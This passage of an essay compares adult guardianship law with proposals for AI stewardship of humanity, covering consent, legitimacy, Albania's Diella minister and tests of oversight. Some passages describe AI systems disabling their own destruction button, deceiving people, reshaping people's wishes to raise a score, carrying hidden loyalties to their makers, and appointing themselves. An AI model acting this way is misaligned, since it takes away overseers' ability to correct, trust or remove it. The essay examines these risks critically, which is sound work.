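With *ξ* at 2, no gain to three other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's loss of her last bit. More generally, the same is true of gains to up to 2^*ξ* − 1 such people. Protecting one person's last bit against any gain to the other roughly eight billion people would require a *ξ* of about 33. Whoever set *ξ* would be deciding how far one person may be sacrificed to benefit others.

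Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with their objective would do several things a good supporter should. It would offer people a manageable number of options and tend to share resources fairly evenly. In one of their examples, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it would ask for confirmation once before carrying out an order. They have not yet tested this theory in experiments.

They also report less welcome behaviour. In one of their models, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power its help gives people. If the truth would make people cooperate less well, the AI might also give them false beliefs about what others will do. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for such deception. An AI that misleads people for the sake of their freedom of choice is no longer supporting their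 decisions.

The objective also depends partly on a theory of the good. If each shade of paint is a separate goal, a choice among 1,000 shades counts for about 10 bits, while the choice between staying at home and moving into care counts for one. Ruth would readily give up choosing the paint to keep her say in where she lives. For the objective to reflect that, someone has to decide which goals to count and how finely to divide them, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen set of goals could mislead the AI.

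### A guardian that shapes the ward's wishes

Suppose Helen becomes Ruth's guardian and controls which friends visit, what Ruth watches on television and who reads her letters. Two years later Ruth says she never cared much for the animal shelter and would like Helen to have the money. Helen can truthfully say she is doing what her mother wants. The uniform act partly guards against this, for example by limiting how long Helen can keep a friend away without a court order, and a suspicious judge can ask people who knew Ruth before the guardianship.

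An AI that aims to satisfy people's wishes can change the world or change what people want. It might be able to satisfy 60 per cent of people's current wishes, or persuade them to want things that are easier to provide and then satisfy 95 per cent. If its designers score it only on the share of wishes satisfied, the second course scores higher. The AI doesn't have to intend to manipulate anyone, since training can reward whatever raised the score. The approval ratings in the Claude conversations suggest how this might happen on a small scale. A developer who trained an assistant only to earn more approval could end up rewarding conversations that distort people's beliefs.

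It is hard to say which wishes the AI should follow instead. If it follows the wishes people had when it took over, it can't gain anything by changing people's minds, but it will hold them to opinions they may have good reasons to abandon. If it follows whatever they want later, it has a motive to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining the AI's goal when people's preferences can change, and finds that every one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious.

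The most appealing answer is to follow the wishes people would have had without the AI's influence, but this works much better for Ruth than for humanity under AI stewardship. Many people live outside Helen's influence and can help a judge imagine what Ruth would have been like without it. Once an AI has settled questions of war, energy and medicine for a generation, and perhaps taught the children too, it has affected everyone's wishes. People could record what they wanted beforehand, or leave some communities outside the AI's authority, but these safeguards would work only if the AI respected them.

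Defenders can fairly reply that something always shapes our wishes. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers all do, and most of us do not think this makes our wishes worthless. But those influences compete. A child who grows up in a strict religious household may meet a sceptical teacher, and a voter who reads one newspaper can buy another. AI advisers from rival developers might compete similarly, as long as people could still dismiss them. A single AI with authority over everyone would face a rival influence only if it allowed one.

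## Appointing a guardian when no court stands outside humanity

Helen cannot make herself Ruth's guardian, however badly Ruth needs one. She has to ask a court, and so does any neighbour or doctor who thinks they could do the job better. A petitioner who had proved that humanity was incapable, and that milder help had failed, would still need somebody to appoint the AI.

### What the court does for Ruth

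Before deciding, the judge hears from Ruth and from her lawyer, if she has one. Having a lawyer seems to matter a good deal. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026) cites a study of Maine, where people facing guardianship generally get a court-appointed lawyer only if they ask, or if the court or its visitor sees a need. In 2021, judges there ordered full guardianship in 56 per cent of cases where the person had a lawyer and 76 per cent of cases where the person did not. With a lawyer, 33 per cent of cases ended without a guardianship, compared with 21 per cent without a lawyer. People who ask for a lawyer are probably more capable than average, so lawyers may not account for the whole difference.

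In 2026, Washington State limited the right to a lawyer to people who object to the guardianship petition. But someone who doesn't understand a petition is unlikely to object to it, so a judge can infer very little from her silence.

The judge is also independent. She is not the petitioner, she will not become the guardian, and she gains nothing if Ruth loses her rights. She sets the limits of the guardian's powers, so Helen cannot define her own job. She chooses among the candidates and can appoint a cousin or a professional instead of Helen.

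### Whether any human body could do the same

People could arrange some form of hearing and legal representation for humanity. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed the climate crisis and reported to the United Nations summit in Glasgow. Each member represented about 80 million people, which is a weak form of hearing, but a larger assembly or a set of national referendums could do better. A lawyer for humanity would get contradictory instructions. Public inquiries deal with this problem by letting each side have its own lawyer, and a hearing on AI stewardship could do the same.

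People could draft the guardianship order, since parliaments and treaty conferences regularly write limits on power. Making a very capable AI keep to it would be much harder. People could also compare candidates, though perhaps only a handful of companies could supply one, and each government would probably favour its own.

Independence is harder to secure, because every human judge would be part of the ward, humanity. The UN Security Council comes closest to having the necessary authority, since its decisions can bind every member state. But any of its five permanent members can block a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the companies that could supply the AI. In an adult guardianship case, this would be like giving two rival candidates for guardian a veto over the court's decision.

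This does not rule out a human court. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court decided a dispute about the pay of federal judges, including its own members. Every federal judge had the same interest in the result, but the rule of necessity allows a judge with a stake in a case to hear it if nobody else can. An AI judge would not belong to the ward, but somebody would have to appoint it, and people would have the same trouble choosing the judge as choosing the guardian.

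### The circle

To grant the petition properly, a world body would have to establish that humanity cannot make certain decisions, that no milder help would be enough, that this particular AI is able and loyal, and that the order sets the right limits. If the body gets all that right, humanity has made an excellent decision about a very powerful technology, which is the kind of decision the petitioner said humanity could not make. If the body is not up to the task, its order has little authority, for the same reason that Ruth's signature has little authority on a contract she cannot understand.

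Guardianship law avoids this circle because the judge's competence does not depend on Ruth's. Evidence that Ruth is confused strengthens Helen's case without making the judge any less able to rule on it. When humanity judges itself, any evidence that it needs a guardian is also evidence that it is unfit to decide whether it needs one.

A defender might propose that a small panel of unusually wise people appoint the guardian, since their good judgment would not show that everyone else judges well. But if such a panel existed and the world would accept its ruling on who should govern humanity, the world might also accept its rulings on pandemics and weapons. Somebody should try that first, because it is a milder remedy than an AI guardian. If the world would not accept the panel's rulings, it has no obvious reason to accept the guardian the panel picks.

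### Fit to choose a delegate, unfit for the task

The defender's best reply is that capacity is specific to each decision. Ruth may be unable to manage her investments but still able to choose Helen to manage them.

In *Re K, Re F*, an English case reported in 1988, Mr Justice Hoffmann held that a person who could not run her own affairs could still validly appoint an attorney to run them, as long as she understood what the appointment meant, including that the attorney could take complete control of her property. Similarly, Scott Kim and colleagues reported in 2011 that more than a third of the people with Alzheimer's disease whom assessors judged incapable of consenting to a drug trial could still appoint someone to make that decision for them.

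Choosing a delegate was easier for these people because it called on different knowledge. Ruth has forgotten how bonds work, but she has known Helen for fifty years. Nobody has known an AI system for nearly as long, and its past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do with far more power. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can choose a surgeon she has never met, but she relies on medical schools, licensing boards and other surgeons to judge the surgeon's competence. If an AI were much more capable than any human expert, nobody could make that judgement for humanity.

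Any assessment of capacity also depends on the stakes. Handing over every large decision at once risks at least as much as making any one of them, so a person unfit to make those decisions is probably unfit to hand them over, unless she can change her mind later.

A made-up example shows how much difference that makes. Suppose humanity faces 100 large decisions and would get 60 of them right on its own. A loyal AI would get 95 right, but a disloyal one only 10. If the appointment is permanent and people are sure of the AI's loyalty with probability *p*, they should expect

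95*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

right decisions. This is better than 60 only if *p* is above 0.59. Now suppose people would recognise a disloyal AI after five decisions and could dismiss it. They would get half a decision right under that AI, on average, and 57 of the remaining 95 on their own, so the expected number becomes

95*p* + 57.5(1 − *p*)

and the appointment is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.07. People who could not tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one with any confidence might reasonably make the revocable appointment, but they should refuse the permanent one. The example leaves out the possibility that one of the first five decisions is a catastrophe. It also assumes that a disloyal AI would let them dismiss it.

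So this solution works for narrow tasks that people can take back, such as scheduling vaccine production, where they would soon see whether the AI was doing well, but it works least well for the broad and lasting authority of AI stewardship.

The defender can also argue that stewardship would help people coordinate. The thirty households on Ruth's street, who cannot agree on a flood wall, might still agree to let a surveyor decide where it goes and who pays. Countries sometimes accept an arbitrator when they cannot settle a dispute, and agreeing once on a procedure can be easier than agreeing on every result. But hiring a surveyor would not require declaring any of the households incapable, as appointing a guardian would.

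### Choosing an agent in advance

Ruth could have made a similar arrangement for herself. Suppose that at seventy, with her mind clear, she had signed what English law calls a lasting power of attorney, naming Helen to look after her money. An independent person would have had to certify that Ruth understood the document and was not under pressure, and a public office would have had to register it before Helen could use it. Ruth could have excluded the sale of her house, and could have cancelled the power of attorney at any time while she had capacity.

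Helen's authority would then come from Ruth, who could sign without a judge first finding her incapable. This fits AI better than guardianship does because it avoids the circularity. People can appoint an AI while they are capable of doing so, without having to claim that they are incapable. They can choose the agent, write the limits and keep the power to cancel. Adelstein's handoff is closer to this than to anything a guardianship court does.

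Someone who fears that people will lose their nerve at the critical moment may want more than an ordinary power of attorney. She may want a Ulysses contract, which binds the signer even if she later objects. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells the men to ignore him if he begs for release. Where the law permits, some people with bipolar disorder authorise doctors, while they are well, to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Governments could likewise agree to let an AI close airports for thirty days if an engineered virus escaped, even if some ministers objected out of panic or to protect their airlines.

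A Ulysses contract depends on knowing in advance which objections to ignore. A psychiatric patient who signs one has been through earlier episodes and can describe how she behaves in them. Circe had warned Ulysses about the Sirens, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed. Humanity has no earlier episode to learn from. If people in 2060 wanted to cancel an AI's authority, they might be panicking, or they might have found out something that the people who signed in 2030 did not know. A short contract about one kind of emergency can still work despite this uncertainty, but under a general contract with no end date, the AI would treat every later change of mind as a symptom of impaired judgment.

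Many people in 2060 would have a more basic complaint, that they never signed. Ruth's power of attorney covers only her own affairs and ends when she dies. Thomas Jefferson raised the same problem about constitutions in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. His contemporaries did not adopt the idea, and most of us live under constitutions we never signed, but we can usually amend them. An AI's authority could expire every nineteen years unless people voted to renew it, but the vote would be a real choice only if they could still manage without the AI.

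There is also no agreement on who could sign for humanity. Governments sign treaties, but a treaty does not normally bind a state that stays out of it, and some governments have little claim to speak even for their own citizens. If every state had to sign, any one of them could block the arrangement. If a majority were enough, the signatories would be granting power over people who had refused. Ruth's neighbours cannot sign a power of attorney on her behalf, however many of them there are. An AI appointed by sixty countries would be the agent of those sixty, and everyone else could fairly regard it as a foreign power.

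Public consent has still become a practical demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. The signatories did not specify which public they meant or how to measure its support. Permission to build such a system is also much less than permission for it to govern. But the signatories were right to put the burden on those who want to go ahead. A poll taken after months of conversation with a persuasive AI would not be good evidence of buy-in, for the same reason that Helen should not certify Ruth's power of attorney.

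### Whether anyone can have authority without consent

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this gives them any right to rule. He calls the contrary inference the expert/boss fallacy, and his answer to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know what Ruth's neighbour should eat, but the neighbour can still send the dietician away. Estlund's objection also applies to a defender of AI stewardship who may say that nobody needs to authorise the AI on humanity's behalf because it would decide better.

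Estlund adds that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI, because it might prove to everyone through its record that it can forecast epidemics, but it could not persuade a Catholic, a Buddhist and a utilitarian in the same way that it knows how much suffering a longer life is worth.

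However, Estlund does not think authority always requires actual consent. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells a passenger to do as she says so she can help the injured. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, and Estlund argues that he is under her authority even if he does. Estlund calls this normative consent. A defender of AI stewardship could say it would be just as wrong to refuse an AI that was the only hope of preventing a disaster.

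That might be correct in a real emergency, but the passenger can see the wreckage for himself, and the flight attendant has no claim to direct his life once the ambulances arrive. The uniform act similarly lets a court appoint an emergency guardian for Ruth with fewer preliminaries than usual, but only for up to sixty days, with one extension of the same length. A general power to make humanity's largest decisions would last far longer than any single emergency, and people could reasonably refuse it.

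The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent offers the defender more support. A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's sake, as a trustee or guardian does. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), Fox-Decent argues that the state is a fiduciary for everyone subject to its power. Its authority rests on its duty to provide a legal order that protects people from domination by one another, whether or not they chose it. Parents likewise have authority over a baby who did not choose them, and must use it for the baby's good. If this is right, the lack of consent does not defeat the case for an AI guardian, just as it does not defeat Helen's.

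But a duty doesn't determine who should hold the accompanying power. Suppose two rival companies each build an AI that sincerely accepts a duty to serve humanity, and the two AIs disagree about nuclear energy. Fox-Decent's principle governs how a guardian must behave, but it gives neither AI a better claim to be the guardian. If Ruth had two equally devoted daughters, a judge would have to choose between them, but there is no court outside humanity to choose between the AIs.

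Fox-Decent has also worked on how to keep trusteeship from becoming benevolent tyranny. According to the introduction to a 2015 issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on states as trustees, he and Ian Dahlman examined cases from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about Indigenous peoples. They proposed a model that requires the state to consult those peoples and include them in decisions about their lands and rights, and under which international law recognises them as sovereign actors themselves. This is close to the opposite of finding a ward incapable. In the same issue, Eyal Benvenisti, who revived the idea of states as trustees of humanity, argues that the law imposes duties on trustees because we lack confidence in them, so he wants international bodies to supervise states. Neither version of trusteeship would support an AI whose only qualification was its own loyalty.

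### Appointment by a company, a state or the AI itself

No world court is likely to hear a petition for AI stewardship any time soon. It is much more likely that a company will supply an AI that everyone comes to depend on, or that a government will put one in charge of its own agencies. An AI might also take control without permission.

In the company's case, the petitioner would own the guardian and there would be no judge. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) compares this with social media platforms, which made it far easier to publish and organise, though many people still doubted their right to set the rules. Some platforms responded by copying courts. Meta created an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned decisions. Abiri thinks such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify a company having that much power over public speech. In his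 view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe the power over them is rightful. That belief can be mistaken, and an AI could win it by flattering people. Still, a company that wanted to act as Helen does would need people's cooperation, which the platforms did not get through good results alone.

An AI that appointed itself would be petitioner, judge and guardian at once. It might be right that humanity was incapable and that it was loyal itself, but a disloyal AI would make the same claims. English law calls someone who starts managing a trust without being appointed a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee through her own wrongdoing. She takes on a trustee's duties and must make good any losses, but this gives her no right to continue. The same should hold for a self-appointed AI. Its power over people would give it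 duties towards them, including a duty to hand that power back if they could safely take it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public contracts, and would remove people from the bidding process. Rama promised that tendering would become "100% free of corruption".

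Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to official figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. This was the kind of lower-stakes trial that Adelstein recommends, but helping citizens find forms is poor preparation for awarding motorway contracts.

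The president, Bajram Begaj, made the appointment official indirectly, through decrees of 12 and 15 September that gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Parliament then approved Rama's whole government with 82 votes out of 140, as Dnews' *Αλβανία* reported. Rama had proposed the system, was responsible for running it, and led the party whose majority approved it, much as if Helen had nominated her own employee as guardian and then chaired the hearing.

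Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama responsibilities with no basis in the constitution or in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, without ruling on the merits, and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the majority held that the provisions concerned only the prime minister and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would legislation. It also held that the lawmakers had no standing to complain of a conflict between branches of government, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

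But the majority did say that Diella is a platform with no legal personality, that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet, and that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court called for human oversight and for a way to suspend such a system if someone might have tampered with its data. The official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible for whatever the system does. Two judges dissented, wanting to decide the merits and arguing that a minister has to be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility.

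On the majority's view, Rama had acquired a tool and kept both the power and the blame, so Albania had not appointed an AI guardian. This rule is sensible, but it covers only who formally holds the power. If officials signed whatever Diella recommended, Diella would in effect be choosing the winners, like the neighbour who decides which of Ruth's options to read aloud.

There is little sign that this has happened. A year after the appointment, El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported that an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found Diella's role in public tenders still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no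 public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. So the case provides no evidence about how well an AI would govern.

The Diella case does provide some evidence about the people behind an AI system. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They have charged the agency's director, who was placed under house arrest. El País found no indication that anyone had used Diella itself for this. Rama had presented the system as immune to bribery, but that immunity would not be enough while staff at the agency in charge of it could take bribes.

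The government has since promised less. In September 2026 its economy minister set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Two months later Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. He says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the event, adds that technology will support every stage of procurement while people still make the decisions.

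## Judging a guardian that is not a human being

Even if people agreed on who could appoint an AI guardian, someone would still have to judge whether a particular AI was fit to serve. Guardianship law was written with human guardians in mind. When a judge questions Helen, both of them know what it is like to be tired, short of money or worried about a parent. The judge relies on this knowledge throughout the case without mentioning it in the order.

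### What a human guardian brings to the job

If Helen moves her mother, Ruth, into a care home ten minutes from her own house, the judge will ask why. Helen says that Ruth kept falling on the stairs. The judge can check the hospital records, but she also knows that a daughter might want a short drive and that people can be sincerely mistaken about their own motives, so she asks whether a home nearer Ruth's friends had a room. She would find it harder to know what to ask an AI, even though it could explain itself at much greater length than Helen, because she has never been an AI and does not know what might tempt one.

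Fear of punishment also helps to keep Helen honest. If she steals from Ruth, a judge can remove her and order her to repay the money, and a prosecutor can charge her. American courts often require whoever manages a ward's money to buy a bond, an insurer's promise to cover any theft. If Helen takes $40,000, the insurer pays Ruth and then pursues Helen for the money, so it has its own reason to check Helen's finances before she starts.

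Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest how a court might punish an AI that has no identifiable owner. When a ship causes damage and its owner hides behind foreign companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an AI's operating funds or "arrest" its software. This might work well for an AI that manipulated a market. But a port can hold a ship because the port authorities are stronger than the crew, and the port can manage without the ship. If an AI ran the world's power grids, stopping it would punish everyone who needed electricity. Compensating humanity for its losses would also be impossible, because everything an insurer could pay with already belongs to some part of humanity.

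Helen may also need a guardian one day, as may the judge and the legislators who wrote the statute, so they all have a selfish reason to keep guardianship decent. An AI will not grow old and pass into the care of its former wards. It might expect newer AIs to overtake it, which would give it a reason to want the strong to treat the weak well, but that reason is weak if its successors are unlikely to follow its example.

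When a human guardian dies or retires, a judge has to choose a successor, which gives the court a chance to notice old mistakes. An AI could serve indefinitely, so people could live for centuries under judgments that suited the first decade. So far, though, developers have replaced AI systems quickly, which creates a different problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back one version of its most advanced model in September and released the next less than two months later. A court that spent a year vetting an AI might find that its developer had already replaced it several times.

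Helen has only one ward. Even Florida's public guardians, who serve people with no one else to act for them, have a standard ratio of forty wards to each professional. An AI could probably give each of a billion people more attention than an official with forty wards can give any of them. But a small caseload limits the harm a bad guardian can do. And a judge who thinks Helen is spending too much on taxis can compare her accounts with those of a hundred other guardians, which would be impossible if everyone had the same guardian.

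### Identical copies and hidden loyalties

AI guardians would also bring risks that human guardians do not, such as identical copies all making the same mistake at once. If 1,000 wards each have a human guardian with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the label on a heart medicine, about ten wards get the wrong dose, and their doctors can see that the other 990 are fine. If identical copies of one AI with the same error rate look after all 1,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody gets the wrong dose and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases.

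For ordinary wards, the copies might still be the better choice, because doctors outside the arrangement would notice the disaster and the developer could correct every copy at once. For humanity, an error that reached everyone might leave nobody able to correct it. People can recover from many small mistakes more easily than from one they all suffer together, even if the average harm is the same.

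An AI's makers could also shape its loyalties. Readers of Forethought's newsletter worried that an owner might rewrite an AI's character after people had handed it power, but a company could also build in a preference for itself from the start. Helen's parents shaped her character too, but a company could train a thousand versions of an AI and keep the one that favoured it most. A small bias would be hard to find. If an AI favoured its maker in one decision out of 10,000, an examiner who checked 1,000 decisions at random would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing an example. Checking only decisions that affected the maker would work better, but a company can profit from many decisions that do not mention it.

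### Public guardians and trust companies

A defender of AI stewardship can reply that many guardians are not Ruth's peers either. Courts appoint public guardians, which may be government agencies, and trust companies, which are businesses that manage other people's money. Neither an agency nor a company can get dementia, and a trust company can outlive several generations of clients.

A trust company acting as guardian is not a human being, but people work for it. If the company overcharges Ruth, a clerk may notice and tell the court, and the manager who ordered it can go to prison. The company owns buildings and investments that a court can seize to repay her. It is also subject to the same law as Ruth and cannot change that law by itself. Its wealth will not help it much when a bailiff arrives, because the police will support the bailiff.

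An AI with a small enough job could fit into this arrangement. If a trust company used one to pay Ruth's bills, the company would still have its staff and assets, and a judge could treat the AI as one of its tools, much as Albania's Constitutional Court treated Diella. So the defender's reply works for an AI that manages one woman's money, but it stops working as the AI's authority grows. An AI that also directed the companies, the courts and the police could ignore a clerk's refusal and decide which laws to enforce.

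### Humans in the service of ants

The difficulty of judging an AI guardian also depends on how much more capable it is than people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines an extreme case in which humans take the AI's place and ants have somehow got them to serve. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. By "aligned" he means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which is how people usually hope to direct AI.

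In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study anything else, so when a disease wipes out whole colonies, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom, and they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants cannot understand what a farm is, even if the humans try to explain.

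Conitzer does not discuss guardianship, but several other memoirs resemble orders a court might make. In one, the humans may only give information, as in supported decision-making. They can tell the ants where to find food, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. In another, the humans may act only in ways the ants would recognise, as under a limited order. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

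The last memoir is about substituted judgment. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would want to send a few ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that the travellers could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would no longer be ants as we know them. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be a best-interests standard based on the Council's idea of what is good for ants.

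Conitzer grants that ants could never have arranged any of this. He also considers whether the gap in understanding between AI and people might stay smaller than the gap between people and ants. AI might understand each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, and people could then still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help, but he finds it hard to be confident about this. Still, unlike ants, people can ask questions, run experiments and write down what they learn for their grandchildren, so the ant comparison is better understood as a worst case than as a forecast.

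The anteater farms are worrying even if the gap is much smaller. An ant that saw only the end of the process would see a human defending it. Ruth might be just as grateful to Helen for chasing a burglar out of the house if she didn't know that Helen had left the door open for him. A human judge could find that out by talking to the neighbours, because leaving a door open is something people understand. With a more capable guardian, the people who approved of the rescue might have no way to discover who caused the danger.

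### Rost's test for an artificial authority

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. Political theorists did not need to state the assumption because it has been true until now.

To see what happens without it, Rost considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has authority over only one defined area, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. National and local governments control everything else. People can override the AI or dissolve its role, and they must renew its authority periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. This arrangement is much more modest than AI stewardship, so any failure he finds in it is likely to be worse under stewardship.

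Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition. He first applies them to human institutions to check that they can be used to distinguish better arrangements from worse ones.

| Dimension | What Rost asks | His human example | His finding for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can its power be justified to the people under it? | A secret risk score that American judges used in sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
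| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU bills | Fails, but better design might help |
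| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The failure on subsidiarity comes from the AI's success. Legislatures that see it doing well will give it more work, and each decision to do so may be democratic. In an emergency it may exceed its mandate, and people will tend to approve afterwards if doing so helped. Most large problems also overlap, so an AI that began with treaties could find good reasons to move into trade. Rost thinks that an independent body with the power to enforce the boundaries might limit this expansion. The danger for resilience is that everything depends on one system. Using several AIs that check each other might reduce that danger.

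Rost doubts that better institutions could fix the other two failures, which concern legitimacy and non-domination. On legitimacy, he distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. An AI is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reached a decision, and engineers may eventually supply those tools. It is incomprehensible if nobody could follow its reasoning even with complete access to it. A patient reader can follow even a judge's difficult 200-page opinion, but Rost expects a superintelligent AI to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could use only reasoning that people can follow. Many philosophers hold that a government must be able to justify its power to citizens in terms they can assess, and he does not see how such an AI could. The problem for non-domination is that people cannot effectively contest the decisions of something so much more capable than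 they are.

The argument is theoretical, and its one author, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, tested no real system. He assumes a single AI throughout and acknowledges that having several might change the results. That would require AIs different enough to make different mistakes, which copies of one model would not be.

Rost also answers the charge that he rigged the test by taking his standards from democratic theory. He says a rigged test would have failed all his human examples, yet central banks largely pass on accountability. This is a fair reply. A related problem is that he calls a gap in ability "radical" once the overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes it nearly true by definition that the checks fail. This leaves open which AI systems, in which jobs, would be that far beyond us.

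How well people can judge an AI guardian probably depends a good deal on the job, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. Almost anyone can check a finished sudoku, and doctors could test an AI's new vaccine on 30,000 volunteers without understanding how the AI designed it. But no such trial could show whether a tax was fair, or how much risk the living should bear for the unborn. Rost himself suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the results, which would exclude many of the decisions AI stewardship is supposed to cover.

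### Checks that fail together

Human institutions usually have several checks that work independently. Rost observes that a central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but a legislature can still question it and replace its governor. He argues that with a superintelligent AI, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all weaken at once, because if people could no longer evaluate what the AI was doing, they could not understand its reasons, assess its performance or contest its decisions.

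Rost gives no figures, but an invented example shows why it matters whether checks fail independently. Suppose three people protect Ruth from her guardian, Helen: a judge who reads the accounts, a lawyer who talks to Ruth, and a neighbour who visits the house. Each misses 20 per cent of abuses. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same abuse only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all miss the same cases, 20 per cent of abuses still go undetected, and two of the three checks add no protection.

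The checks may also share only some of their misses. Suppose each of the three checks misses 200 of 1,000 abuses. Of those 200, 100 escape all three checks, perhaps because the guardian hides them very well, and the other 100 are unrelated mistakes.

| How the three checks fail | Abuses that all three miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 8 |
| Half on the same cases, half unrelated | About 101 |
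| All on the same cases | 200 |

Adding a fourth check of the same quality would reduce the 8 to fewer than 2, but the 101 only to about 100. So a committee, an auditor and a court supervising an AI could add little to one another if each relied on the AI's own explanation of a decision that none of them could follow. A check that depends on something else would be more useful. Ruth's neighbour does not have to understand Helen's accounts to see that the fridge is empty, and people under an AI's authority could count how many children were in hospital or test whether the water was clean. These checks are crude, but an AI would have to deceive people in a quite different way to defeat them.

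### Dahl's case against rule by the wise

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl examined the idea that the people best qualified to govern should do so. He called this guardianship, meaning a whole political system, like the rule of philosophers in Plato's *Republic*, rather than a court order for one adult. He took the idea seriously because it has an obvious appeal. We do not let young children run their own lives, and we trust pilots and surgeons to do things we could not do ourselves.

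Dahl replied that besides technical skill, rulers need to know which aims are worth pursuing and to want the common good more than their own. A physicist may know what a nuclear warhead can do without having any special insight into how many deaths a country should risk to deter an attack. Rulers with great power are also likely to confuse their own interests with everyone else's. Somebody has to choose them and be able to remove them, and there are few encouraging examples of this in history. People under a guardian class could not refuse its laws the way a patient can refuse an operation, even from a surgeon she trusts. Dahl also thought that people learn to be responsible by governing themselves, and would lose this chance if others always governed for them.

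Parts of the case against guardianship rest on human limits. One AI might know more about physics, medicine and law than any cabinet of experts, and it would have no children to favor. As Rost notes, a superintelligent AI might meet demands on knowledge that Dahl thought no human could, and the deeper objections to guardianship would then have to hold without the argument that no guardian could know enough.

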